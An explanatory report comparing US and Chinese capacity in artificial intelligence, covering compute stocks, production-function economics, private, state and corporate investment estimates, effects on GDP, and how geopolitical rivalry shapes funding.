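# US–China competition in AI: investment, public debt, data and talent

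## What national AI capacity is made of

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, showing that the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems and produce all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models. Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, and each closely watches what the other puts into it. The inputs are money and what it buys: specialised chips, data, and the time of a fairly small number of researchers and engineers. Any comparison of the two countries depends on how these inputs combine. Both governments also owe a great deal, and economists disagree about how far their debts will limit the effort.

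### Making and running a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. Most of them grew out of language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text. Such a model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Training sets the values of the parameters. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) describes how a training program goes through an enormous body of text and, for each word, shifts the parameters slightly so that the model becomes more likely to predict that word correctly. The compute this requires, meaning the processing power that chips supply, grows roughly with the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters, so doubling both takes about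 four times as much. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and graded answers, until it follows instructions and completes long tasks.

The training run that produces a released model uses a small share of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. The ratios are similar at Chinese companies. Running a finished model for users, which engineers call inference, takes additional compute for every answer.

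People decide which experiments get the chips and keep tens of thousands of processors synchronized. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that hardware accounts for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff for a quarter to a half. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they treat as the working unit of frontier AI in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid.

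### Defining national AI capacity

National AI capacity is a country's ability to develop, run and use advanced AI with resources it can count on. This differs from having the best model at a given moment, since that model may depend on inputs that belong to someone else. The United Arab Emirates, for example, produced the respected Falcon models on American chips and under American export conditions. Capacity also differs from wide use. Most of the world's governments and firms reach frontier AI through the online services of foreign companies, and they can use a great deal of it without developing any themselves.

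People most often confuse AI capacity with self-sufficiency. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures the two separately. It measures national power in AI by adding up a country's total computing power and the number of frontier models it can field, and it measures sovereignty as the domestic share of those totals, from 0 to 1. A country with one small cluster and one home-made model would score 1 for sovereignty and close to nothing for power. The US and China lead in AI, but neither is self-sufficient, since both rely on Taiwanese factories and on foreign lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Governments also disagree about what they are seeking. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says there is no consensus definition of "sovereign AI", though by mid-2026 CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects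 under that name in 67 countries.

The words "can count on" are the most important part of the definition. Companies that rent compute abroad can train models and serve customers only as long as the provider and its government allow it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced systems. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both systems off for everybody. Foreign customers got the more widely used model back on 1 July. The order concerned models rather than rented chips, but the risk is much the same because the service runs under another country's law. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains, but this doesn't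 reduce American capacity because their providers answer to the same government as they do. Compute rented abroad therefore adds to a country's capacity, but it counts for less the greater the risk of losing it.

The other case is a country that runs a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No foreign government can switch off a copy on domestic machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can set up such a service for sensitive work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt a model to its own language for a few million. If it has chips and competent staff, the country can then run and use advanced AI on terms it controls. It still can't develop the next model, and the foreign developer may decide not to publish one. The copy may also be less capable than the leading models. In a joint British and American government test in July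 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

A country can own the inputs to AI without being able to use them well. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, calls this a conversion problem: good research may never reach the firms that should apply it, and a publicly owned data centre may depend on its supplier's software and prices.

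### How the inputs combine

Economists describe the way inputs turn into results with a production function. A simple one for AI is

output = A × K^a × D^b × L^c

where K is compute, D is data, L is skilled labour and A is know-how, the algorithms and craft that get more out of the same inputs. Output means progress in AI by whatever yardstick one prefers, such as test scores or patents. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one per cent. Money has no letter of its own because it works by buying K, D and L. Know-how is harder to buy, and its effect is large: by Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

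If a country doubles its compute while A, D and L stay the same, output rises by a factor of 2^a. Douglas and Verstyuk use exponents of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour, counting data as part of compute. With these values, doubling compute alone raises output by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), and doubling the number of researchers alone raises it by about 74%. Doubling output through compute alone would take 32 times as much compute.

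Douglas and Verstyuk based those exponents on American research firms, not AI companies. These firms pay their staff about 80% of the value they add, and under textbook competition each input's share of income equals its exponent, so the exponent for staff is 0.8. They compared the resulting formula with five decades of AI papers, patents and test results. It fits the long trend well, since papers and patents doubled about every ten years while compute doubled about every two. It underpredicts recent progress on machine-learning tests, which doubles every two and a half to three years, and they suspect that AI's share of all computing rose much faster than their data allow for.

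The 0.2 exponent may also be too low for today's frontier. If hardware makes up half to two-thirds of the cost of a frontier model, the same textbook reasoning gives an exponent of 0.5 to 0.67, and doubling compute alone would add 41% to 59%. But hardware's share of costs may differ across a whole research field, so neither estimate is clearly right, and the gap between them is wide enough to change most conclusions about what chips are worth.

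In this formula inputs can make up for one another. With exponents of 0.2 and 0.8, a country that lost half its compute could restore its output with 19% more researchers. The opposite case is a recipe with fixed proportions:

output = A × the smallest of K/k, D/d and L/l

The lowercase letters stand for the amount of each input needed to produce one unit of output. Suppose a unit takes 1,000 chips and 10 researchers, and A is 1. A country with 100,000 chips, 500 researchers and enough data for 80 units produces 50 units, because it runs out of researchers first. If it buys another 100,000 chips, it still produces 50. If it hires 300 more researchers, it produces 80, the most its data allows. Clancy and Naugle describe a physical version of this problem, in which a country accumulates chips but lacks the electricity or cooling water to run them.

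In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and staff could replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, which suggests that the two replace each other easily. But frontier models grew over the same period, which made full-scale experiments more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the figure fell to roughly zero, which means that compute and staff are used in fixed proportions.

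The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every developer's research compute always equalled a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, although the two sources may define research and training differently. Cunningham and colleagues add that the strength of any one input can change over time. Inputs may well replace each other over a modest range, but not once one of them is very scarce.

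Much of the public argument about the two countries depends on which case holds. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly seven to one. If know-how and data are equal, and the exponents are 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for researchers, China could draw level with about 64% more researchers than the United States. With exponents of 0.5 each, it would need seven times as many. With fixed proportions and chips as the scarce input, no number of researchers would be enough. People who expect American limits on chip exports to hold China back are assuming something close to fixed proportions. Those who expect Chinese engineers to work around the limits are assuming something close to the 0.2 and 0.8 case, and those who think China's large population of internet users will decide the matter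 are treating data as the scarce input.

The same disagreement runs through the debate on AI that improves itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a temporary lead could become a lasting one once AI systems help to build their successors. That is plausible if machine labour can replace compute. If it can't, even a very large number of automated researchers would be limited by the supply of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a middle position, in which people or AI can do any research task but one task cannot make up for another, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

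### Chips installed and chips bought

The K in these formulas is a stock, meaning everything installed and working at a given moment. The chips a country buys in a year are a flow. This year's stock equals last year's, minus what has worn out or become obsolete, plus this year's purchases. Headlines often confuse stock and flow, which matters more than usual in AI because purchases are so large relative to the existing stock. AI companies measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip designed by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock had tripled during that year. About 13 million of the 20 million were therefore less than a year old.

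The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, a country with a large stock and small purchases loses its position within two or three years, and a latecomer with money and a supplier can catch up about as fast. China's difficulty is supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

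Chips start running one to two quarters after they are sold, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million delivered were running at the end of 2025. China's stock is harder to estimate. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but this excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) would raise the share to about 8%. The staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026) advise treating the Chinese figures in their own comparison as lower bounds. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn against adding up public supercomputers, private training clusters and commercial cloud centres as if they were the same thing, because a highly ranked supercomputer may be unsuited to training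 models or closed to outsiders.

### Who does what in each country

In the United States, private companies build most of the AI capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, develop the leading models. The hyperscalers, a handful of very large cloud companies, own most of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Washington mostly sets the terms, through export controls, government purchasing and, since June 2026, a standing review of frontier models before release. China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, are also companies, and Huawei supplies chips. But the Chinese state is more directly involved in deciding where money goes. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania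 and Laskai (2020) described its government guidance funds, which are state-backed, take stakes in firms and try to attract private money. They expected inefficient spending and market distortions alongside any gains. Tran describes how ministries and local governments carry out national coordination at several levels, and notes that English-language evidence on how the money moves is patchy.

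## How much each country invests in AI

Most published estimates put American AI investment at 4 to 23 times China's. They differ mainly because they count different kinds of money. According to the South China Morning Post's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), a single note from CICC, a Chinese investment bank, put American venture capital for AI in 2025 at $175 billion, nearly 30 times China's $6 billion. The note put spending by large technology companies at only six times China's. CICC's total for private and state money over several years was $563 billion in the United States and $165 billion in China, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1.

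### Money that private companies raise

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The count covers financing rounds, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes share listings, takeovers and AI spending that companies like Amazon and Alibaba fund from their own revenue.

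A few huge deals drive the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was more than three times the Chinese figure. The gap is much smaller over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025, American AI companies raised $757.3 billion and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a little under 6 to 1. The Chinese figure for 2025 is uncertain. CICC's $6 billion came from the data firm PitchBook, but PitchBook's later note, *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026), gives $10.5 billion. That is less than half the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion, although Chinese companies raised another $9.1 billion in the first months of 2026.

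Private investment also becomes a worse measure of total AI investment as AI companies go public. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*, which cites the New York Times. That money doesn't count as private investment, though it will fund much the same things as Anthropic's earlier rounds.

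### State money

Stanford HAI warns that its comparison probably understates China's investment in AI, because it excludes government-backed funding. It cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, of which $184 billion went to AI companies. For the United States, Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. The two figures cover different kinds of funding, because guidance funds invest in companies, while federal agencies buy services or pay for research.

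Both totals cover several years, so adding them to the 2025 figures requires estimating an annual average. If the Chinese funds paid out the whole $184 billion in the ten years to 2023, they averaged about $18 billion a year. The American average is $1.7 billion. Adding these averages to private investment gives roughly $288 billion for the United States and $31 billion for China, which lowers the ratio from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

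Even that may overstate China's investment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated from 2018 data that guidance funds put at most several billion dollars a year into private AI companies, and it cautioned that reported fund totals may be too high. Larger figures usually count money that has been promised. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for all guidance funds over two decades, but that total covers every industry and counts capital that backers have committed, which the funds have not necessarily spent.

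### What large companies spend from their own cash

Far more money goes through capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. The research firm Trivium China (2026) puts the American hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure at $760 billion for 2026. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, expects about $100 billion from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, up from about $35 billion in 2024, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. The American figure is nearly eight times the Chinese one. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, reached the same ratio in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, put American data-centre investment in 2025 at about ten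 times China's.

The gap narrows when more Chinese companies are counted. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, adds Huawei, the three state telecom operators, two AI developers and four independent data-centre operators. It forecasts 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) for 2026, twice the 2025 figure, against about $800 billion in the United States, or nearly 6 to 1. It is a little unclear which companies the forecast covers, because ByteDance is not among the 13 firms Rhodium lists, yet Rhodium names ByteDance's enlarged plan as the biggest source of this year's growth.

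China's AI investment is hard to measure, partly because ByteDance publishes no accounts and leases nearly all of its data centres, so the buildings appear on its landlords' books. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Bank of America expected Chinese AI capital expenditure of up to 700 billion yuan in 2025, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, but Rhodium's growth rate implies that actual spending was about 460 billion.

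American figures are easier to find but include spending that has little to do with AI in America. Amazon's capital expenditure covers warehouses as well as servers. The hyperscalers also build abroad. According to Stanford HAI's list of announcements for 2025, Amazon pledged more than $35 billion to India and Google pledged $6.4 billion to Germany.

### Operating costs and the ratio of 4 to 1

The China Finance 40 Forum team argued that counting only the largest technology companies' spending gives too narrow a view. It estimated total AI spending in China at about $220 billion for 2026, made up of $160 billion in capital expenditure by the technology giants and others and $60 billion for training and running models. It put the American total at $840 billion, about four times the Chinese total.

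The two totals probably don't count the same things. The Korea Times breaks down only the Chinese total, but the American total of $840 billion is close to other estimates of American capital expenditure alone. Bloomberg Intelligence, for example, forecasts $740 billion for data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*. If the American total includes little or no operating cost, the fair comparison is $840 billion against $160 billion, a little over 5 to 1.

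Capital expenditure leaves out some of what Chinese companies spend on AI, so there is a case for counting some operating costs too. Rhodium found that Tencent's operating cash flow for the second quarter of 2026 included about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, nearly as much as its capital expenditure of 59 billion yuan. Chinese developers also rent Nvidia-equipped data centres in Southeast Asia, which are not counted as Chinese investment. And a company like DeepSeek spends some of the money it might have spent on better chips on engineers who get more out of worse ones. But American developers also spend heavily on training and inference, so counting these costs only for China would make the gap look smaller than it is.

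| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Main things left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 | State funds, share listings, large firms' own cash |
| Private investment plus an average year of state money | about $288bn | about $31bn | 9 to 1 | Share listings, large firms' own cash |
| Capital expenditure of the largest technology firms, 2026 (Trivium China; SemiAnalysis, in UDN) | $760bn | about $100bn | 8 to 1 | Telecom operators, independent data centres, operating costs |
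| Capital expenditure with a wider Chinese group, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | about $800bn | $139bn | 6 to 1 | Smaller Chinese firms, operating costs |
| Capital expenditure of all Chinese firms, 2026 (China Finance 40 Forum, in The Korea Times) | $840bn | $160bn | 5 to 1 | Operating costs |
| The same plus Chinese training and inference | $840bn | $220bn | 4 to 1 | Probably American operating costs |

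The best-supported estimate of the ratio of US to Chinese spending on AI in 2026 is 5 or 6 to 1. The ratio of 23 to 1 is a fair measure of how much easier it is for American start-ups to raise money, but a poor measure of total spending.

### Counting money twice, and counting promises

Adding the rows of such a table together would count much of the money more than once. Suppose investors put $10 billion into OpenAI, which pays it to Oracle for computing power, and Oracle uses it to buy chips. The same $10 billion then appears as private investment, as OpenAI's operating cost and as Oracle's capital expenditure, for a total of $30 billion. This pattern is normal because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

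Some AI investment returns to the investor as revenue. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use it to buy Nvidia's chips. China has similar circular financing on a smaller scale. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have bought stakes in several AI start-ups, and Rhodium describes the independent developers as major buyers of the hyperscalers' compute. In Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*, an analyst at UBS Securities argued that China has no such financing because parent companies fund the leading developers from their own cash flow, but that describes in-house teams such as Alibaba's and ByteDance's, not the start-ups.

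Announcements are an even less precise guide to spending. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Trivium China pointed out that officials had given the same number in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment their guidelines would prompt. That is about $60 billion a year, much of which Chinese companies might have spent anyway. In the US, Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched at the White House in January 2025, was widely reported as a $500 billion project, but the plan was for $100 billion to $500 billion by 2029.

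Companies can also invest more than they planned. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would invest $53 billion in AI from 2026 to 2028, and the Hindustan Times article doubted that the company could buy enough chips to spend that much. But Alibaba's capital expenditure in April to June 2026 was 67.68 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. If most of that was for AI, Alibaba would spend the $53 billion in five or six quarters at that rate.

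### What a dollar buys

Economists usually adjust for prices when they compare spending in rich and poorer countries, since a dollar buys more where wages and rents are low. The adjustment normally makes China's spending look bigger. It partly applies to AI, because land, construction labour, some equipment and AI engineers cost less in China than in the United States.

Computing power, by contrast, costs more in China. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026, as UDN reported, that a unit of computing power from Chinese-made chips requires two to four times as much capital expenditure as one from imported chips. Chinese chips also deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing power per watt, so the same work needs three to ten times the electricity. Imported chips can cost even more when bought through unofficial channels. A seller on a Chinese second-hand platform asked nearly $3 million for a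 server with Nvidia's advanced chips, about eight times the American price, according to UDN. This is one asking price in a small market, but it had risen fivefold since January. Nvidia has since announced that it will stop exporting chips to China.

Goldman Sachs expects Chinese-made chips to exceed half of shipments in 2026, but each is weaker. For a rough calculation, suppose they supply a third of the new computing power at three times the American cost per unit of computing power, and the rest comes from imports at American prices. The average cost per unit is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.67 times the American cost. Rhodium's $139 billion would buy what about $83 billion buys in the United States, and the ratio would widen from 6 to 1 to nearly 10 to 1. The ratio would be about 8 to 1 if Chinese chips cost only twice as much, and between 11 and 12 to 1 if they cost four times as much.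 Cheaper land and labour would lower these ratios somewhat, while smugglers' mark-ups would raise them.

The size of the American lead depends on the physical measure. Epoch AI's newer count, which UDN also cites, puts American companies' computing power at nearly eight times that of Chinese companies in June 2026, including smuggled chips. The lead in data-centre capacity is smaller, at 56 gigawatts to 24, but gigawatts measure electricity, and Chinese-made chips do much less computing per gigawatt. If progress depends mostly on researchers, as Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.8 for labour implies, China's lower salaries could outweigh its higher chip prices.

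### AI's share of economic growth

The China Finance 40 Forum team also projected that rising investment by the big American cloud providers will add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026, while AI capital expenditure by all Chinese companies will add less than 0.4 points to China's. These contributions depend on how much investment rises from the year before, so a company that spends $100 billion every year adds nothing to growth in the second year.

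The figures of 0.34% for China and 1.3% for the United States appear to be the increase in AI spending divided by GDP. Rhodium's forecast implies that Chinese AI capital expenditure will rise by about 470 billion yuan in 2026, which is 0.34% of a GDP of around 140 trillion yuan. For the United States, 1.3% of a GDP of about $31 trillion is about $400 billion, roughly what the hyperscalers would add by doubling their spending to $800 billion.

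The problem with this method is that GDP measures what a country produces, and the United States imports much of its AI hardware. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. If an American company builds a data centre for $100 million and spends $60 million of that on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. If the same proportions held for the whole build-out, the 1.3 points would fall to about 0.5.

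Other evidence suggests that 1.3 points is too high. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that total spending on data centres in the United States, including their equipment, has reached 0.8% of GDP. Data-centre investment can hardly add 1.3% of GDP in one year if the total is 0.8%. Part of the difference must be hyperscaler spending abroad or on other assets.

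The same caution applies to two popular claims about the American economy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that growth in the first half of 2025 was only 0.1% without information-processing equipment and software. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) attributes nearly half of American growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI capital expenditure. Estimates of growth without AI should exclude both the investment and the imports that came with it, which would make the remaining growth higher.

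For China, by contrast, counting only domestic capital expenditure gives too low a figure, because it misses what China earns from data centres in other countries, including America. Capital Economics, a research firm, calculated that AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to China's nominal growth in the first four months of 2026, up from 0.4 in 2025, according to CTech's *The AI boom is giving China’s economy a powerful new boost*. InnoLight, a Chinese maker of the optical parts that link servers, tripled its foreign revenue in the first half of 2026 and now makes nearly 95% of its sales abroad.

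It is hard to say how much AI adds to China's growth. Yicai's opinion article *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026) estimates only 0.3 to 0.5 points a year, even counting related industries, spillovers and exports. The Capital Economics figure overstates the gain in real output because it measures nominal growth, which includes price rises, and Aldasoro and colleagues find that higher prices account for a large part of the global boom in AI exports. Chinese exports also contain imported parts, which do not add to China's GDP. Domestic AI investment probably adds more to American growth than to Chinese growth, but by much less than the figures of 1.3 and 0.4 suggest.

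### Company results in 2026

Companies in both countries have kept raising their budgets. In July, Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its planned AI spending for 2026 to $205 billion. Caixin Global (2026) reported in September that Meta had raised the lower end of its capital expenditure range, which is now $130 billion to $145 billion. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter, and Rhodium's half-year total of 208 billion yuan implies that they spent more than twice as much in the second.

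These budgets now use up nearly all the cash that the companies' other businesses bring in. Meta's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 91% in the second quarter, to $784 million. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was $14 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $191 billion in all of 2025, and the five have made up the difference mainly by issuing bonds. The combined figure for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's profit for April to June fell by 75%. As recently as the third quarter of 2025, Chinese cloud companies spent only half of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure, compared with 71% for American ones, according to UBS Securities.

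American companies have much more AI revenue to offset their spending. The six largest Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Epoch AI's data. Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, estimates that China's AI developers earn less than $11 billion, under 8% of the $139 billion that Chinese companies are spending. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," DeepSeek's founder said. Rhodium still expects Chinese capital expenditure to reach $193 billion in 2027, though Logan Wright, who co-wrote its report, thinks that in the long run a lack of money may hold China back more than the chip shortage.

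## How rivalry raises and restricts AI funding

Competition between the United States and China may bring money into AI, as many people assume, but it also takes money away, because each government now blocks investment and trade that would otherwise pay for AI. The argument that rivalry increases funding and speeds up progress has four steps: leaders believe that AI will decide national power, they therefore pay for it or clear its path, companies raise more capital as a result, and the extra capital moves the frontier faster. The evidence is good for the first step and thinner for each later one.

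### What the leaders believe

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The Biden administration assumed that AI might come to match people at most tasks, and that China could do irreversible damage by getting there first. The Trump administration puts more weight on commercial leadership, but officials still talk of a race. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed new chip controls in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because they would protect "America's lead in the AI race".

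Companies may have taught Washington to talk about AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The United States is far ahead by any measure of total spending, so his claim could only be true of a narrower category, such as government spending. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Dozens of AI defence firms spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and such spending rose by more than 60 percent over a year, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

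Lobbying can't explain China's 2017 plan, though, and both governments have acted on their beliefs even when doing so hurt their own companies. Washington forbids Nvidia to make some profitable sales, and Beijing has cancelled the sale of one of its most admired start-ups. Politicians would be unlikely to do either if they only wanted to please an industry.

### What Washington pays for, and what it makes easier

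Direct public money reaches American AI through defence contracts, chip subsidies and share purchases. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The best-known military figures are much larger, but they are limits on spending that the army need not reach. It can order up to $10 billion from the software company Palantir and up to $20 billion from the weapons maker Anduril over ten years. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president said of his company's agreement in Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Actual orders are smaller, such as the $192 million worth of targeting systems the army ordered from the two companies in August 2026 and the $48 million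 of ammunition-tracking software it bought from Palantir in September.

The Pentagon has also asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones and other autonomous weapons. Nearly $54 billion of that was in a $350 billion spending bill that the Republicans planned to pass without Democratic votes. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, analysts think the bill will probably not pass once the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Even if the money came, most of it would buy aircraft, boats and sensors, which add little to frontier AI.

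The US government has moved from giving chipmakers grants to buying shares in them. It bought about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) notes that $5.7 billion of this came from unused grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 such deals announced by Washington, worth around $30 billion, with 14 in chips and most of the rest in minerals, quantum computing and energy. Intel's share price has since risen, making the government's stake worth roughly $41 billion. The roughly $30 billion in deals is less than 4% of the $800 billion or so that large American technology companies are spending in 2026.

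Other help costs the Treasury little. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, offer federal land for them, and consider loans, loan guarantees and tax incentives. American Affairs finds legal obstacles to building power plants, transmission lines and data centres in the United States, so a faster permit can be worth more than a subsidy. A loan guarantee lowers the borrower's interest rate from the start and costs the government nothing unless the borrower defaults.

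Tariff relief can be worth even more. In April 2025 the White House exempted servers and chips from its new "reciprocal" tariffs. A 20% tariff would add $12 million to the cost of a $100 million data centre with $60 million of imported servers. At the same proportions, the exemption would save $96 billion a year on $800 billion of spending, three times the value of the whole share portfolio. The real figure is lower, since some of the spending happens abroad. The same government had just introduced the tariffs, so the exemption did more to prevent a cut in investment than to increase it.

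### What Beijing asks of companies

In its plans, China's central government asks companies to use AI as well as build it. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) treats AI as the means of upgrading industry. It calls for self-reliance in chips and computing power, and for progress in "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The "AI+" programme extends the use of AI to the whole economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines with a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Factories, hospitals and local offices are supposed to find uses for the technology, which gives AI developers customers they might not otherwise have.

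Local governments also support AI companies with industry funds, start-up incubators, rules that steer public purchasing towards AI, and vouchers that start-ups can spend on computing power, according to American Affairs. But China regulates algorithms much more closely than the US does, so its companies get more help than American ones with buildings and machines but have less freedom with software.

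Analysts disagree about whether all this amounts to a race with the United States. In *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that American companies are investing heavily in data centres in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. He said Chinese companies and officials are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Chan made the same case to Congress. If he is right, China has no equivalent to the American build-out, and a lead in the largest models won't determine who gains most from AI. JPMorganChase describes a similar split, with the United States betting on frontier AI and China on wide use.

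China's approach seems to be only partly a choice. Chan names limited access to chips and capital among its causes, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also connects China's focus on deployment to its constraints. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is large enough to show that the company is still interested in scale. Beijing's interest in factories and robots looks genuine, and China had plenty of manufacturing to apply AI to before the chip controls began. But the leading Chinese developers would probably train larger models if they could get the chips. They compete in several races partly because the first is too expensive.

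### Whether the money would have come anyway

The third step is the weakest. Companies have raised enormous sums during the rivalry, but not necessarily because of it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to customers who want more of it, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and access to their models. Expected profit gives them a reason to invest even without competition from China. They also fear one another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which warned that the leading developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a competitor from overtaking them. A company without that protection has to keep spending even if all its competitors are American.

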